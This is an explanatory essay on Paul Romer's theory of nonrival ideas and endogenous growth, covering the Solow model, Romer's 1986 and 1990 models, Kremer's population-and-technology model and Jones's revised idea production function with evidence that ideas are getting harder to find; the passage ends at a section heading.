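# Paul Romer's nonrival ideas and increasing returns in growth theory

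## Growth theory before Romer, and the 1986 model of knowledge as capital

Paul Romer, an American economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with William Nordhaus, developed his theory of economic growth to try to explain why income per person can keep rising for centuries. The theory starts from the difference between a machine and its design. Only one workshop can use a lathe at a time, so a second workshop needs another lathe. But any number of workshops can use the drawings for the lathe at once, without leaving the first workshop with any less.

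Economists call the lathe a rival good, because one person's use of it prevents another's, and the drawings a nonrival good. Separately, a good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, describes rivalry as a purely technological attribute, whereas excludability also depends on the legal system. Computer code is nonrival under any law, but encryption or a ban on copying can make it excludable. Ideas are usually only partly excludable. A patent stops competitors from building the lathe, but their engineers can still learn from studying it. Skills are rival, like the lathe. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

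Romer did not arrive at this formulation until 1990. His first model, from 1986, treated knowledge as a kind of capital. He developed it in response to a theory in which capital means machines and buildings.

### Solow's model and the limits of capital

That theory begins with a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow wrote it as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. He assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. With increasing returns to scale, output would more than double. He also assumed diminishing returns to capital, meaning that if the number of workers stays the same, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. A common form with both properties is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), with α between zero and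 one. If α is one third, doubling capital and labour together doubles output, while doubling capital alone raises it by only about 26%.

Suppose that people save a fixed share s of output and turn it into new capital, and that the labour force grows at a rate n. Capital per worker rises when saving exceeds the amount needed to give new workers as much capital as existing workers have. If r is capital per worker, the change in r each year is s × r^α − n × r. The table shows the results for a saving rate of 20 percent, labour force growth of 2 percent and α of one third.

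| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Saving per worker | Needed to equip new workers | Growth of capital per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 18% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 3% |
| 27 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.2% |
| 31.6 | 3.16 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |

Saving rises with output, which grows more and more slowly as capital accumulates, but the investment needed to equip new workers rises in proportion to capital. Saving just covers that investment when capital per worker reaches 31.6. From then on, capital, labour and output all grow at 2 percent a year, and output per worker stops growing. A higher saving rate does not make growth in output per worker permanent. If people saved 40 percent of output, output per worker would settle at 4.47, about 41 percent higher, and would then stop growing again.

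Solow knew that the result depends on the shape of the production function, and worked out an exception. If capital can produce something without any labour, its marginal product (what one more unit adds to output) may never fall below a positive floor. When the saving rate times that floor exceeds n, the growth rate of the labour force, capital and output per worker rise for ever. With the usual function the floor is zero, so this cannot happen.

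Solow got lasting growth per worker in the usual case by multiplying the production function by a technology term A(t) that rises with time. If A grows at 1 percent a year and α is one third, output per worker eventually grows at 1.5 percent, because better technology also leads to more capital per worker. (Solow's printed formula gives a lower figure because it counts only the growth that comes through the extra capital.) But the model does not explain why A rises. Firms in it do no research, and nobody pays for any. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, recalls that when Romer took up the subject in the early 1980s, graduate schools still taught productivity growth as something the rest of the economy could not influence.

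The model also did a poor job of explaining differences between countries. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, illustrates this with the Philippines, where output per worker in 1960 was about a tenth of the American level. If the two countries had the same technology, capital in the Philippines must have been extremely scarce and therefore extremely productive. To grow as fast, the United States would have needed a saving rate some thirty times that of the Philippines, but its investment share was at most twice as high. This gap does not refute the theory by itself, since counting schooling as a second kind of capital, as Greg Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil later did, reduces the factor of thirty to about three.

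### The 1986 model

Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, made the growth of knowledge the result of decisions by firms. A firm gives up some output today and spends it on research, which adds to its own stock of knowledge, k. Other firms learn part of what it finds, because it can neither patent new knowledge perfectly nor keep it wholly secret. This leak is an externality: a benefit to others for which the producer receives no payment. Each firm's output therefore depends on its own k, on the sum of all firms' knowledge, K, and on its other inputs, x, such as labour and machines. (The capital letter K stands for knowledge in this model, and for physical capital almost everywhere else in growth theory.)

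Returns to scale are constant in the inputs the firm controls, k and x, but increasing once K is included. Suppose a firm's output is k^0.5 × K^0.7 × x^0.5. If one firm among thousands doubles both its knowledge, k, and its other inputs, x, its output doubles, since K hardly changes. If it doubles only k, its output is multiplied by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. If every firm doubles its k while x stays fixed, K doubles too, and each firm's output is multiplied by 2^0.5 × 2^0.7 = 2^1.2, or about 2.30.

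The exponents on knowledge add up to 1.2, and a sum above one distinguishes this model from earlier ones. Kenneth Arrow had proposed in 1962 that firms learn from one another's investment, but in the cases Arrow studied the combined effect was too weak to stop diminishing returns, and growth died out if the population stayed constant. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.3, for instance, doubling knowledge throughout the economy would raise output only 1.74 times, and each further addition to knowledge would raise output by less than the one before. With a sum above one, each addition raises output by more than the one before, even with a fixed population and a fixed stock of machines. Romer defended this as a plausible conjecture, since the alternative was that Newton, Darwin and their contemporaries had "mined the richest veins of ideas" and left later scientists with poorer ones.

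Increasing returns normally destroy competition. A firm that more than doubles its output when it doubles its inputs has lower costs the larger it grows, so it can undersell smaller rivals until it has the market to itself. Romer avoided this by placing the increasing returns outside the firm, a device that goes back to Alfred Marshall in 1890. Each firm takes K as given, has constant returns to the inputs it controls, and gains nothing from size. If a firm in the example pays each of those inputs what its last unit adds to output, half of its revenue goes to its own knowledge and the other half to its other inputs, with nothing left over. Competition survives because firms use K without paying for it. If a firm also paid for K by the same rule, its payments would total 1.7 times its revenue.

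Under this solution, firms do too little research. When a firm adds to its knowledge, it gets 0.5/1.2, or about 42 percent, of the total gain in output, and the rest goes to others. The firm weighs only its own share against the cost. All firms would be better off if they agreed to do more research, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and new firms could benefit without joining it. A government can correct the problem with a subsidy. Romer shows that for a production function of this form, the right subsidy is a constant share of research spending, or 58 percent with these exponents.

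If knowledge becomes ever more valuable as it accumulates, consumption might grow so fast that the sum of all future well-being is infinite, and then it makes no sense to ask which plan is best. Romer ruled this out by assuming strongly diminishing returns to research. If z is a firm's research spending relative to its stock of knowledge, and m is the highest rate at which knowledge can grow, then in Romer's worked cases knowledge grows at the rate m × z/(m + z). When m is 2 percent, spending 2 percent of the stock yields growth of 1 percent, spending 10 percent yields 1.67 percent, and spending an amount equal to the whole stock yields 1.96 percent. Romer gave the example of nuclear fusion, which might be achieved in twenty years by spending less than 1 percent of national output each year, but could not be achieved by next year with any amount of money.

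Growth in the model can therefore speed up forever while staying below a ceiling, here 1.2 times 2 percent, or 2.4 percent a year. In one worked case, where people value every extra unit of consumption equally, growth rises steadily towards that ceiling. The gap between two otherwise identical countries can also widen, because a small early lead in knowledge makes further research more rewarding. A larger country also grows faster than a smaller one.

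### The evidence for rising growth

In Solow's model, growth slows as a country accumulates capital, so a long record of accelerating growth would support Romer's model. Using Angus Maddison's historical estimates, Romer examined the country with the highest output per hour worked in each period. He reasoned that followers grow partly by imitation, while the leader's growth reflects the frontier of knowledge. Productivity in the Netherlands fell by 0.07 percent a year between 1700 and 1785. In the United Kingdom it grew by 0.5 percent a year from 1785 to 1820 and by 1.4 percent from 1820 to 1890, and in the United States it grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1890 to 1979.

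Romer then tested for an upward trend in the growth of output per person in each of 11 countries, mostly using growth rates measured by decade. He estimated the probability that the later of two randomly chosen decades had faster growth, which would be 50 percent without a trend. The estimates ranged from 58 percent in Sweden to 81 percent in Norway. He could reject the hypothesis of no upward trend at the 5 percent level for five countries (France, Denmark, the United States, Italy and Norway) and at the 10 percent level for eight.

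The American result depends heavily on the starting date, as Romer reported. In pairs of decades since 1800, growth was faster in the later decade 68 percent of the time, and the probability of a figure that high arising by chance is 3 percent. If the series starts in 1870, the figure drops to 56 percent and the probability rises to 29 percent, which is no evidence of a trend. Jones, using a longer record, also finds little acceleration. He puts American growth in output per person at a fairly steady 2 percent a year for about 150 years. Growth was much faster after industrialisation than before it, but the data give little support to the stronger idea that growth at the frontier keeps accelerating.

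Romer also turned to growth accounting, which compares the growth of output with that of measured inputs, because a rising trend does not establish its own cause. John Kendrick had found that American output grew 1.06 to 1.30 times as fast as all inputs together between 1929 and 1969, even when the inputs included intangible capital. Increasing returns would produce such a gap, but so would errors in measuring the inputs, especially knowledge, and Romer did not treat the figures as decisive.

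Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, credited Romer's 1986 article with helping to set off a "wildfire revival" of the field. Jones counted 49 papers on growth from 1973 to 1983 that later received more than 1,000 citations each, and 266 from 1986 to 1996, although new data on many countries also contributed to the increase.

### Romer's second look at capital investment

Romer had remarked in 1986 that k could also stand for a bundle of knowledge and machines in fixed proportions. A 1987 paper adopted that interpretation and argued that every unit of capital investment also raises the technology available to all firms. Its main evidence was a robust correlation showing that countries that invest a larger share of their output tend to grow faster. If the investment causes the growth and brings enough new technology with it, capital accumulation avoids the diminishing returns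 in Solow's model.

Romer (1990), in *Capital, Labor, and Productivity*, a study for the Brookings Institution, tested this with data on 112 countries from 1960 to 1985. He regressed growth on the investment share, controlling for population growth, average income, government spending and separate effects for Africa and Latin America. On average, one more percentage point of output invested went with about 0.18 points of extra growth. If new technology makes up for diminishing returns, this effect should be as large in countries that already invest a great deal. Romer found that it fell from 0.4 in the countries with the lowest investment shares to 0.2 in those with the highest. Those figures are averages over all of a country's investment. In the same equation, the estimated effect of one further point was roughly zero for the countries that invested the most.

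Romer stressed that this work was exploratory, and the size of the effect varied with the variables chosen. The estimates indicated that investment brings too little new technology to cancel diminishing returns, though they could not rule out that it brings some. Romer therefore withdrew the 1987 claim and concluded that something other than physical investment "must be decisive for long-term productivity growth". By then Romer also had a theoretical objection to the 1986 model. The model assumed that a firm must double its research results, along with its other inputs, to double its output, but a second factory can use the same design.

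## The 1990 model: nonrival ideas, increasing returns and monopoly pricing

### The replication argument

A company can double a factory's output by building an identical factory with identical machines and equally skilled workers. Economists had long used this replication argument to justify constant returns to scale. Romer pointed out that the company does not need to copy the design of the product, because both factories can work from the same drawings.

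Let X stand for all the rival inputs (workers, skills, machines, buildings), A for the stock of ideas, and F(A, X) for output. Doubling X alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If better ideas also raise output, doubling both A and X must more than double output, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Returns to scale are therefore constant in the rival inputs and increasing in all inputs together.

In Romer's example, a company spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, which hold 2 trillion bytes in total. (Romer's text mistakenly says "2 trillion megabytes".) A second factory and another 100 workers double output to 4 trillion bytes with no further design work. Suppose that 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With that design,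 two factories and 200 workers, the company would have doubled every input and tripled its output, making 200,000 drives that hold 6 trillion bytes. The factor of three depends on how much the extra engineering improves the drive, but any improvement would more than double output.

In *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, a shorter article from the same year, Romer (1990) took examples from newspaper reports of industrial theft. (A nonconvexity here is roughly a technology with increasing returns.) Two former employees of Du Pont had demanded $10 million to keep quiet about how the company made Lycra. General Electric valued its investment in turbine-blade designs, which another firm had illicitly obtained, at more than $200 million. General Electric could still use its drawings after the theft.

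Skills such as the ability to add are rival inputs, so the second factory cannot use the skills of workers who are busy at the first. Skills also disappear when the person who has them dies. Because each person has only a lifetime to learn, skill per person cannot grow without limit, whereas the stock of designs can.

In *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Dietz Vollrath objects that skills are also nonrival, but highly excludable because they are very expensive to copy. After years of training, the tennis players Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal copied enough of Roger Federer's skills to beat him some of the time. The replication argument still holds if skills are excludable rather than rival. A company that opens a second factory still has to hire or train a second workforce at about the same cost as the first, so it must double its skilled staff along with its machines.

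### Why competition cannot pay for ideas

If the disk-drive company sold in a perfectly competitive market, competition would push the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more. Its revenue would then cover only wages and the return on the factory, leaving nothing to pay for the 10,000 hours of engineering.

This follows in general from Euler's theorem, a result about functions with constant returns. Suppose that 100 workers and 50 machines make 1,000 units of output. Adding 1 percent to each input, or one worker and half a machine, adds 1 percent to output, or 10 units. The marginal product of a worker plus half that of a machine is therefore 10 units. Multiplying by 100 shows that paying all 100 workers and 50 machines their marginal products would take the entire 1,000 units. If output is proportional to A, paying for ideas in the same way would take another 1,000 units, bringing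 total payments to twice the output.

Vollrath, in *What Assumptions Matter for Growth Theory?*, reduces the problem to three statements, of which only two can be true: output has constant returns in the rival inputs, nonrival inputs receive some of the income, and rival inputs earn their full marginal product. Romer accepts the first because of replication and the second as fact, so he must give up the third.

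The 1986 model avoided this choice by treating a firm's own knowledge, k, like a machine. In the earlier example, with output of k^0.5 × K^0.7 × x^0.5, doubling the other inputs, x, multiplied a firm's output by only 1.41. But if k is the result of research, a second factory can use it as well, so doubling x alone must double output. The exponent on x must therefore be 1, and payments to x use up all the revenue. Doubling k too would multiply the firm's output by 2.83. Increasing returns, which Romer had placed outside the firm, would then also occur inside it, and competition could not be sustained.

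Defenders of price-taking replied that some inputs, such as land or managerial talent, are in fixed supply, so a firm cannot double all its inputs. Romer answered that these inputs have other uses. A talented manager will leave unless the firm pays them their full marginal product, so that income is not available for research. Perfect patents would not restore price-taking either, because a patent is itself a monopoly.

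Later economists have looked for ways around the argument. Martin Hellwig and Andreas Irmen showed in 2001 that competitive firms can pay for research if each firm's costs rise steeply enough with its output, because the price then exceeds the cost of all but the last unit. That assumption rules out the identical second factory. Michele Boldrin and David Levine argued in 2008 that people get access to an idea only through a rival object, such as the first copy of a new product, which its inventor can sell. Their argument is strongest when copies are slow or expensive to make, which is why it fits something like software so poorly.

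### What Nordhaus and Shell had already seen

Kenneth Arrow had described the difficulty in 1962 under the name "indivisibility", and Romer did not claim to have discovered it. He considered Arrow's word imprecise, since an indivisible input such as a large plant usually lowers average cost only up to some scale, while a design lowers it however much the firm sells. In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer recalls coming across better terms from public finance, "rivalry" and "excludability", by accident in a textbook by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler while revising the 1990 paper.

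In William Nordhaus's 1969 model, inventors earned their reward from fixed-length patents, which created "a multitude of temporary little monopolies on information". The model produced steady exponential growth, but at a rate proportional to population growth, which Jones says looked like a limitation from the standpoint of Romer's 1990 paper. Karl Shell came closer still in 1973. According to Jones, Shell was the only one of these earlier writers to use the replication argument to derive increasing returns and to see that paying ordinary inputs would leave nothing for inventors.

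Shell's *Inventive Activity, Increasing, Returns, Industrial Organization, and Growth* describes the three arrangements that his 1973 paper compared. In the first, the government finances all invention and the rest of the economy is competitive. In the second, a monopolist owns all capital and knowledge. The third is monopolistic competition, in which many firms each have some control over their own price and pay for innovation out of the extra income from advanced technology. Romer later built on monopolistic competition, but Shell's versions of it were not fully worked out and gave no stable exponential growth. Few economists followed them up. By January 2019, Google Scholar listed 143 citations of Shell's paper and 297 of Nordhaus's.

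### The three sectors

Romer's economy has a fixed number of workers, L, and a fixed stock of human capital, H, meaning education and training. People with human capital choose between research and ordinary production.

The research sector produces designs for new kinds of capital goods, so A is simply the number of designs. Its idea production function is

new ideas per year = δ × H in research × A,

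where δ measures how productive researchers are. If δ × H in research is 0.02, a stock of 1,000 designs grows by 20 in a year. Once the stock reaches 2,000, the same researchers produce 40. An engineer today may have no more schooling than one a hundred years ago, but can draw on all the design problems that other engineers have solved since.

In the second sector, a firm buys a design, holds a patent on it for ever, and makes and rents out the machine. The third sector produces final output from labour, human capital and all the available types of machine:

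Y = (H in production)^a × L^b × [x₁^(1−a−b) + x₂^(1−a−b) + …],

where x₁ is the number of machines of the first type, and so on. The exponents a and b measure the importance of human capital and labour. If both are one third, eight machines of a single type contribute 8^(1/3), or 2, to the sum in brackets, while eight machines of eight different types contribute 8. New designs keep capital from running into the diminishing returns of Solow's model, because people can invest in new types of machine instead of adding more of the old ones. Doubling labour, human capital and the total amount of capital doubles output if the number of designs stays the same. Doubling the designs too multiplies it by about 3.17.

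A design in this economy can be used to make a machine and to help researchers design other machines. Romer assumes that a patent makes the first use completely excludable and that the second is completely nonexcludable, so researchers pay nothing for what they learn from existing designs.

The patent lets its owner charge more than the machine costs to supply. The most profitable price is that cost divided by (1−a−b), or three times the cost when a and b are one third. At this price, two thirds of the rent is profit. Firms bid for each new design until its price equals the present value of the profits. At an interest rate of 6 percent, a patent that earns $60,000 a year forever sells for $1 million. The buyer makes only a normal return, and the researchers receive the rest.

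Romer solves the problem that Euler's theorem creates by having capital earn only a third of its marginal product. Labour and human capital in production each receive their full marginal product, a third of output. The remaining third is spent on renting machines. A competitive market would pay all of it to the owners of capital, but in the model they receive only a ninth of output, and the other two ninths pay for designs.

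Monopoly profits can finance an idea only if someone can keep others from using it. *Economic Growth, Technological Change, and Climate Change* (2018), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to Romer's Nobel prize, notes that some basic research does not meet this condition and may be best done at universities.

### The growth rate

Two relations between growth and the interest rate, r, determine the outcome. On the production side, people with human capital move between research and production until both pay the same. A higher interest rate reduces the present value of a patent's future profits, so fewer people do research and growth is slower. Setting the two wages equal gives

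g = δH − Λr, where Λ = a/[(1−a−b)(a+b)].

The other relation comes from saving. Let ρ measure impatience, and ω the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. People who expect to be richer later need a higher interest rate to persuade them to save now, so r = ρ + ωg. Substituting this into the first equation gives the growth rate in equilibrium:

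g = (δH − Λρ)/(ωΛ + 1).

If a = b = 1/3, ρ = 0.02, ω = 2 and δH = 0.11, then Λ is 1.5 and growth is (0.11 − 0.03)/(3 + 1) = 0.02, or 2 percent a year. The interest rate is 6 percent, and about 18 percent of human capital goes to research.

If H doubles, so does δH, and growth rises to (0.22 − 0.03)/4, or 4.75 percent. Growth more than doubles because there are more people and a larger fraction of them, nearly 22 percent, choose to do research. If δH is 0.03 or less, research is unprofitable and growth is zero. Romer suggested this might help explain why growth was absent in prehistory and in some poor, closed economies.

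The number of workers, L, does not appear in the formula. More workers raise the demand for machines and therefore the value of a design, but they also raise what human capital can earn in production, and the two effects cancel exactly. A subsidy for buying machines has no effect on growth for the same reason. In the 1986 model, which assumed that knowledge and capital grew together, such a subsidy would have raised growth. Romer warned that the exact cancellation depends on the chosen equations, and that with slightly different ones the net effect could be positive or negative. The effect of the interest rate is more robust. If ρ falls from 0.02 to 0.01, growth rises to about 2.4 percent.

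Opening trade between two identical countries has the same effect on growth as doubling H. Without trade, engineers in both countries solve the same problems. Romer remarked that those in one country could go on holiday without reducing world output if the other country shared its designs. A large population is no substitute for this kind of trade, so Romer thought China and India had much to gain from it.

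Romer's best evidence came from the historian Kenneth Sokoloff, who studied patenting in the United States in the early nineteenth century. Patenting rose sharply in counties next to a new canal or a newly dredged river. This supports the claim that a larger market encourages invention, but it does not establish that a larger economy grows faster permanently.

### Why the market does too little research

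Romer also worked out the growth rate that a planner would choose in order to maximise people's well-being. With Θ = a/(a+b), it is

g* = (δH − Θρ)/(ωΘ + 1 − Θ).

In the example, Θ is 0.5 and the optimal growth rate is 0.10/1.5, or about 6.7 percent, more than three times the market rate.

One reason for the gap is the markup. The owner of a new design must earn the reward through a monopoly price, and so captures only a share 1−a−b of the net gain in output, here one third. The other reason is that each design makes all later researchers more productive, and they pay nothing for it. The table separates the two effects. In its third row, inventors receive the whole net gain in output from their own designs, but still nothing for helping later research.

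| Case | Growth per year | Share of human capital in research |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 2% | 18% |
| Market, with twice the human capital | 4.75% | 22% |
| Market, with the markup problem corrected | 5% | 45% |
| Social optimum | 6.7% | 61% |

These figures are only an illustration and probably exaggerate the gap. In the equations, the markup depends on capital's share of output, so with a share of one third, patent owners charge three times their cost, far more than most firms can.

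It is also less certain that the market does too little research than Romer's model suggests, because his new machines never make old ones obsolete. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt were developing a model in which each innovation replaces an existing product, so part of an inventor's profit comes at the expense of an earlier inventor. In their model, the market can do too much research, even though later researchers still learn from earlier ones. Romer acknowledged this possibility but cited estimates in which both the private and the social return on research seemed high compared with other investments, which suggested that there was too little research.

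If that is right, the direct remedy is to subsidise research. Romer's second choice, for governments that cannot do this, was to subsidise education and training, because human capital also earns less than it is worth to society. He considered investment subsidies a weak and possibly harmful response if the real problem was "too many lawyers and MBAs and not enough engineers".

### The assumption behind unbounded growth

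Growth in the 1990 model never slows down because the output of new ideas is proportional to A, the existing stock of ideas. If output rose only with the square root of A, a constant research effort that produced 2 new designs a year from a stock of 100 would produce 4 from a stock of 400 and 20 from a stock of 10,000. The growth rate would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.2 percent. People would also leave research for production, which would slow growth further.

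Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". The proportional form made the algebra easy, and he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. This was an empirical question, and later tests went against the assumption.

Jones also points out that once new ideas are proportional to A, growth no longer needs nonrivalry in the production of goods. Suppose that ideas were rival, like machines, and that output were A^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × L^(1/3), where K now stands for physical capital and returns are constant in the three inputs together. If A still grew at 2 percent a year and the population stayed constant, output per person would grow at 1 percent a year forever. Romer's increasing returns in goods production would then seem unnecessary. But Jones notes that the idea production function has increasing returns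 of its own, since doubling both the researchers and the stock of ideas quadruples the flow of new ones. Nonrivalry is one possible reason why that function should hold, because it lets every researcher use all of A at once.

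## The scale effect and its revision, 1993 to the present

In Romer's 1990 model, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Economists call this a strong scale effect. Under a weak scale effect, a larger economy has a higher level of income but grows no faster in the long run than a smaller one.

Comparing countries is a poor test of either, because ideas cross borders. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, noted that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people. He therefore studied the world as a whole over a very long period and then regions that had no contact with one another.

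### More people, more ideas

Nobody measured technology for most of history, but Kremer could use population as a substitute. Thomas Malthus had argued that better technology increases the population rather than income per person. Suppose output depends on technology, A, the population, L, and a fixed amount of land. If land's share of output is one third, output is A × L^(2/3) and income per person is A/L^(1/3). The population grows when income per person is above some customary level and shrinks when it is below. If A doubles, income per person doubles at first. The population then grows until it is eight times as large, which doubles L^(1/3) and returns income per person to its old level. The population's growth rate is therefore three times that of A.

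Kremer took the other half of the model from the theory of nonrival ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result, so A grows at the rate θ × L, where θ measures how productive people are at research. New ideas make it possible to feed more people, so the population grows at the rate 3θ × L, in proportion to its own size.

Growth of this kind is much faster than exponential. The population's growth rate doubles every time its size does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

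| Years from start | Population | Growth per year | Years to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 25 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 12.5 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 6.25 |

The doubling times add up to 100 years, so the population becomes infinite after a century. Steady growth at 1 percent would have multiplied it by only about 2.7. Because 1/L falls by the same amount every year, the population after t years is its starting size divided by (1 − g × t), where g is the initial growth rate. The denominator reaches zero after 1/g years. Economists call this explosive or hyperbolic growth. In 1960 the engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar equation to historical data and announced, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

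### The population record

In the estimates Kremer collected, the world's population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.04 percent from then until the year 1, and by 0.07 percent from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was growing at 2 percent. Across 37 periods since one million BC, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.5 percentage points higher. When the population was near zero, growth was too, as the model predicts.

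The early figures are guesses from archaeology, and much of the fit of a simple regression comes from recent centuries. But the coefficient hardly changed when Kremer gave more weight to longer periods or used only data since 200 BC, and three other sets of population estimates gave broadly similar results. Kremer also considered whether technology might have accelerated independently of population. To match the record, each doubling of A would have had to multiply its growth rate by eight, and nothing like that happened in the twentieth century.

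A natural experiment provided separate evidence. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas from melting ice separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, and then by Australia. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the water rose. The probability that the five regions would rank in order of size by chance is 1 in 120.

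The model fits the sizes of the differences less well. When Kremer set θ to match the Old World's population density in 1500, the model predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, where the actual figure was about 0.36. It also required an effect of population on growth more than six times as strong as in the regression. With only five regions, which also differed in soil and climate, the comparison is inconclusive, but it makes it hard to argue that population was irrelevant.

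The loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. Kremer's explanation is that a population can grow only so fast. Once technology outran it, income per person began to rise, and at high incomes parents chose smaller families, partly because their time had become more valuable. World population growth fell from 2 percent a year in the 1960s to 1.8 percent in the 1980s, although the number of people had risen by almost half. (Since 2017, economists have asked whether AI could take the place of population in the loop.)

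### Rising research effort, flat growth

Ending the loop did not remove the strong scale effect. If the growth rate of A is still proportional to the number of researchers, growth should speed up whenever that number rises. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones pointed out that research effort had risen greatly in the decades after the Second World War, while productivity growth had stayed flat or declined.

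Bloom, Jones and colleagues extended this test to individual products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; revised version published in the *American Economic Review*, 2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers, a ratio that is constant in Romer's model. For the American economy as a whole, they measured A by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided spending on research and similar investments by the average earnings of college-educated men. This method gives less weight to less able researchers if employers pay them less.

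Research effort by this measure has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, a 23-fold increase. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold, mostly because effort rose and partly because growth slowed. If growth had risen in proportion to effort, as it does in Romer's equation, an economy that grew at 2 percent in the 1930s would now be growing at 46 percent.

The clearest case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or 35 percent growth a year. Bloom and colleagues used the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers to estimate that maintaining this growth took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Other ways of dividing up the whole industry's budgets gave estimates from 8 to 26 times as many.

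In farming, research productivity for corn, soybean and wheat yields fell by between 3 and 10 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, depending on the crop and the measure of research. Cotton was an exception on one of the two measures. In medicine, each clinical trial on breast cancer was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s and less than one by 2006, although the figure had risen in the decade before this decline. Among 469 listed companies with three decades of data, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8 on average, while sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 9.2. Fewer than 5 percent of these companies had roughly constant research productivity.

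### The revised equation

Jones changed the idea production function by adding one term:

growth rate of A = θ × researchers × A^(−β).

If β is zero, this is Romer's equation. If β is positive, each doubling of A multiplies the number of researchers needed for the same growth rate by 2^β. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help each researcher find more new ideas, but too few to maintain the same percentage growth. When β is above 1, each researcher finds fewer new ideas as A grows. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares this to a pond in which every fish caught makes the next one harder to catch.

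The table gives some of the 2017 estimates of β.

| Case | β | Researchers needed after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| Listed companies (sales) | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Whole economy | 3.4 | 10.6 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips have the lowest β. An 18-fold increase in effort sustained about 21 doublings of transistor numbers, whereas the productivity of the whole economy has doubled fewer than three times since the 1930s. Jones, using a later version of the estimates, gives a β of about 3 for the whole economy.

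For A to grow at a constant rate, the number of researchers must rise exactly as fast as A^β, which grows β times as fast as A. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of A = growth rate of research effort / β.

With a β of 3, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year sustains growth in A of about 1.3 percent. If growth in effort then fell to 1 percent a year, growth in A would decline slowly toward about 0.3 percent, and would still be 0.6 percent after fifty years. If research effort stopped growing, A would keep rising, but its growth rate would approach zero.

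This equation turns the strong scale effect into a weak one. If research effort is growing at 4 percent a year and a government doubles the number of researchers overnight, growth in A jumps from 1.3 to 2.7 percent. It falls to 1.6 percent after 25 years and eventually returns to 1.3 percent, but A ends up 26 percent higher (a factor of 2^(1/3)) than it would otherwise have been. A permanent research subsidy works in the same way. Economists call such growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research but lasts only if research effort keeps growing.

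A country can increase its research effort for a long time by moving people into research from other jobs, but not forever, because the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%. Eventually effort grows no faster than the population, unless each researcher becomes more productive for some other reason. If population growth is n and output per person is proportional to A^σ, long-run growth in income per person is σ × n/β. Edmund Phelps derived a similar result in 1966 and came to believe it. In 1968 he wrote of not wanting to halve the population of the past "for fear of losing Mozart in the process". William Nordhaus, who reached a similar conclusion in 1969, called it a "peculiar result".

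The revised equation also complicates Kremer's account. If A enters as above and land's share is one third, population growth is proportional to L^(1−β/3). With a β of 3, the exponent is zero, and growth would not have accelerated over the past million years. Kremer had tried to fit both the ancient record and modern growth with one equation and got a β of 0.6. He used modern population growth of 1 percent a year, but the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured grew more than four times as fast. Growth can still accelerate with a β of 3 if land's share is smaller. With a share of one tenth, the exponent is 0.7. β may also vary over time. Jones sees no obvious reason why it should be constant, since ideas may be easier to find in some periods than in others, just as a mine can have rich veins between poor ones.

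### Why nonrivalry matters more

Jones pointed out that Romer's linear equation would sustain growth even if ideas were rival. If β is positive, however, sustained growth in A requires a growing number of researchers and, in the long run, a growing population.

Suppose that β is 1 and that population and research effort both grow by 1 percent a year, so that A does too. If ideas are nonrival and output per person is proportional to A, income per person also grows by 1 percent a year. If ideas were rival, they would have to be divided among people like machines, and both the amount per person and income per person would stay the same. With rival ideas and a β of 3, A would grow more slowly than the population, and income per person would fall. Rival ideas could raise income per person only if β were below 1. The correction to Romer's equation therefore makes his main point, that ideas are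 nonrival, more important, at least for values of β like those measured for the whole economy.

### More products instead of harder ideas

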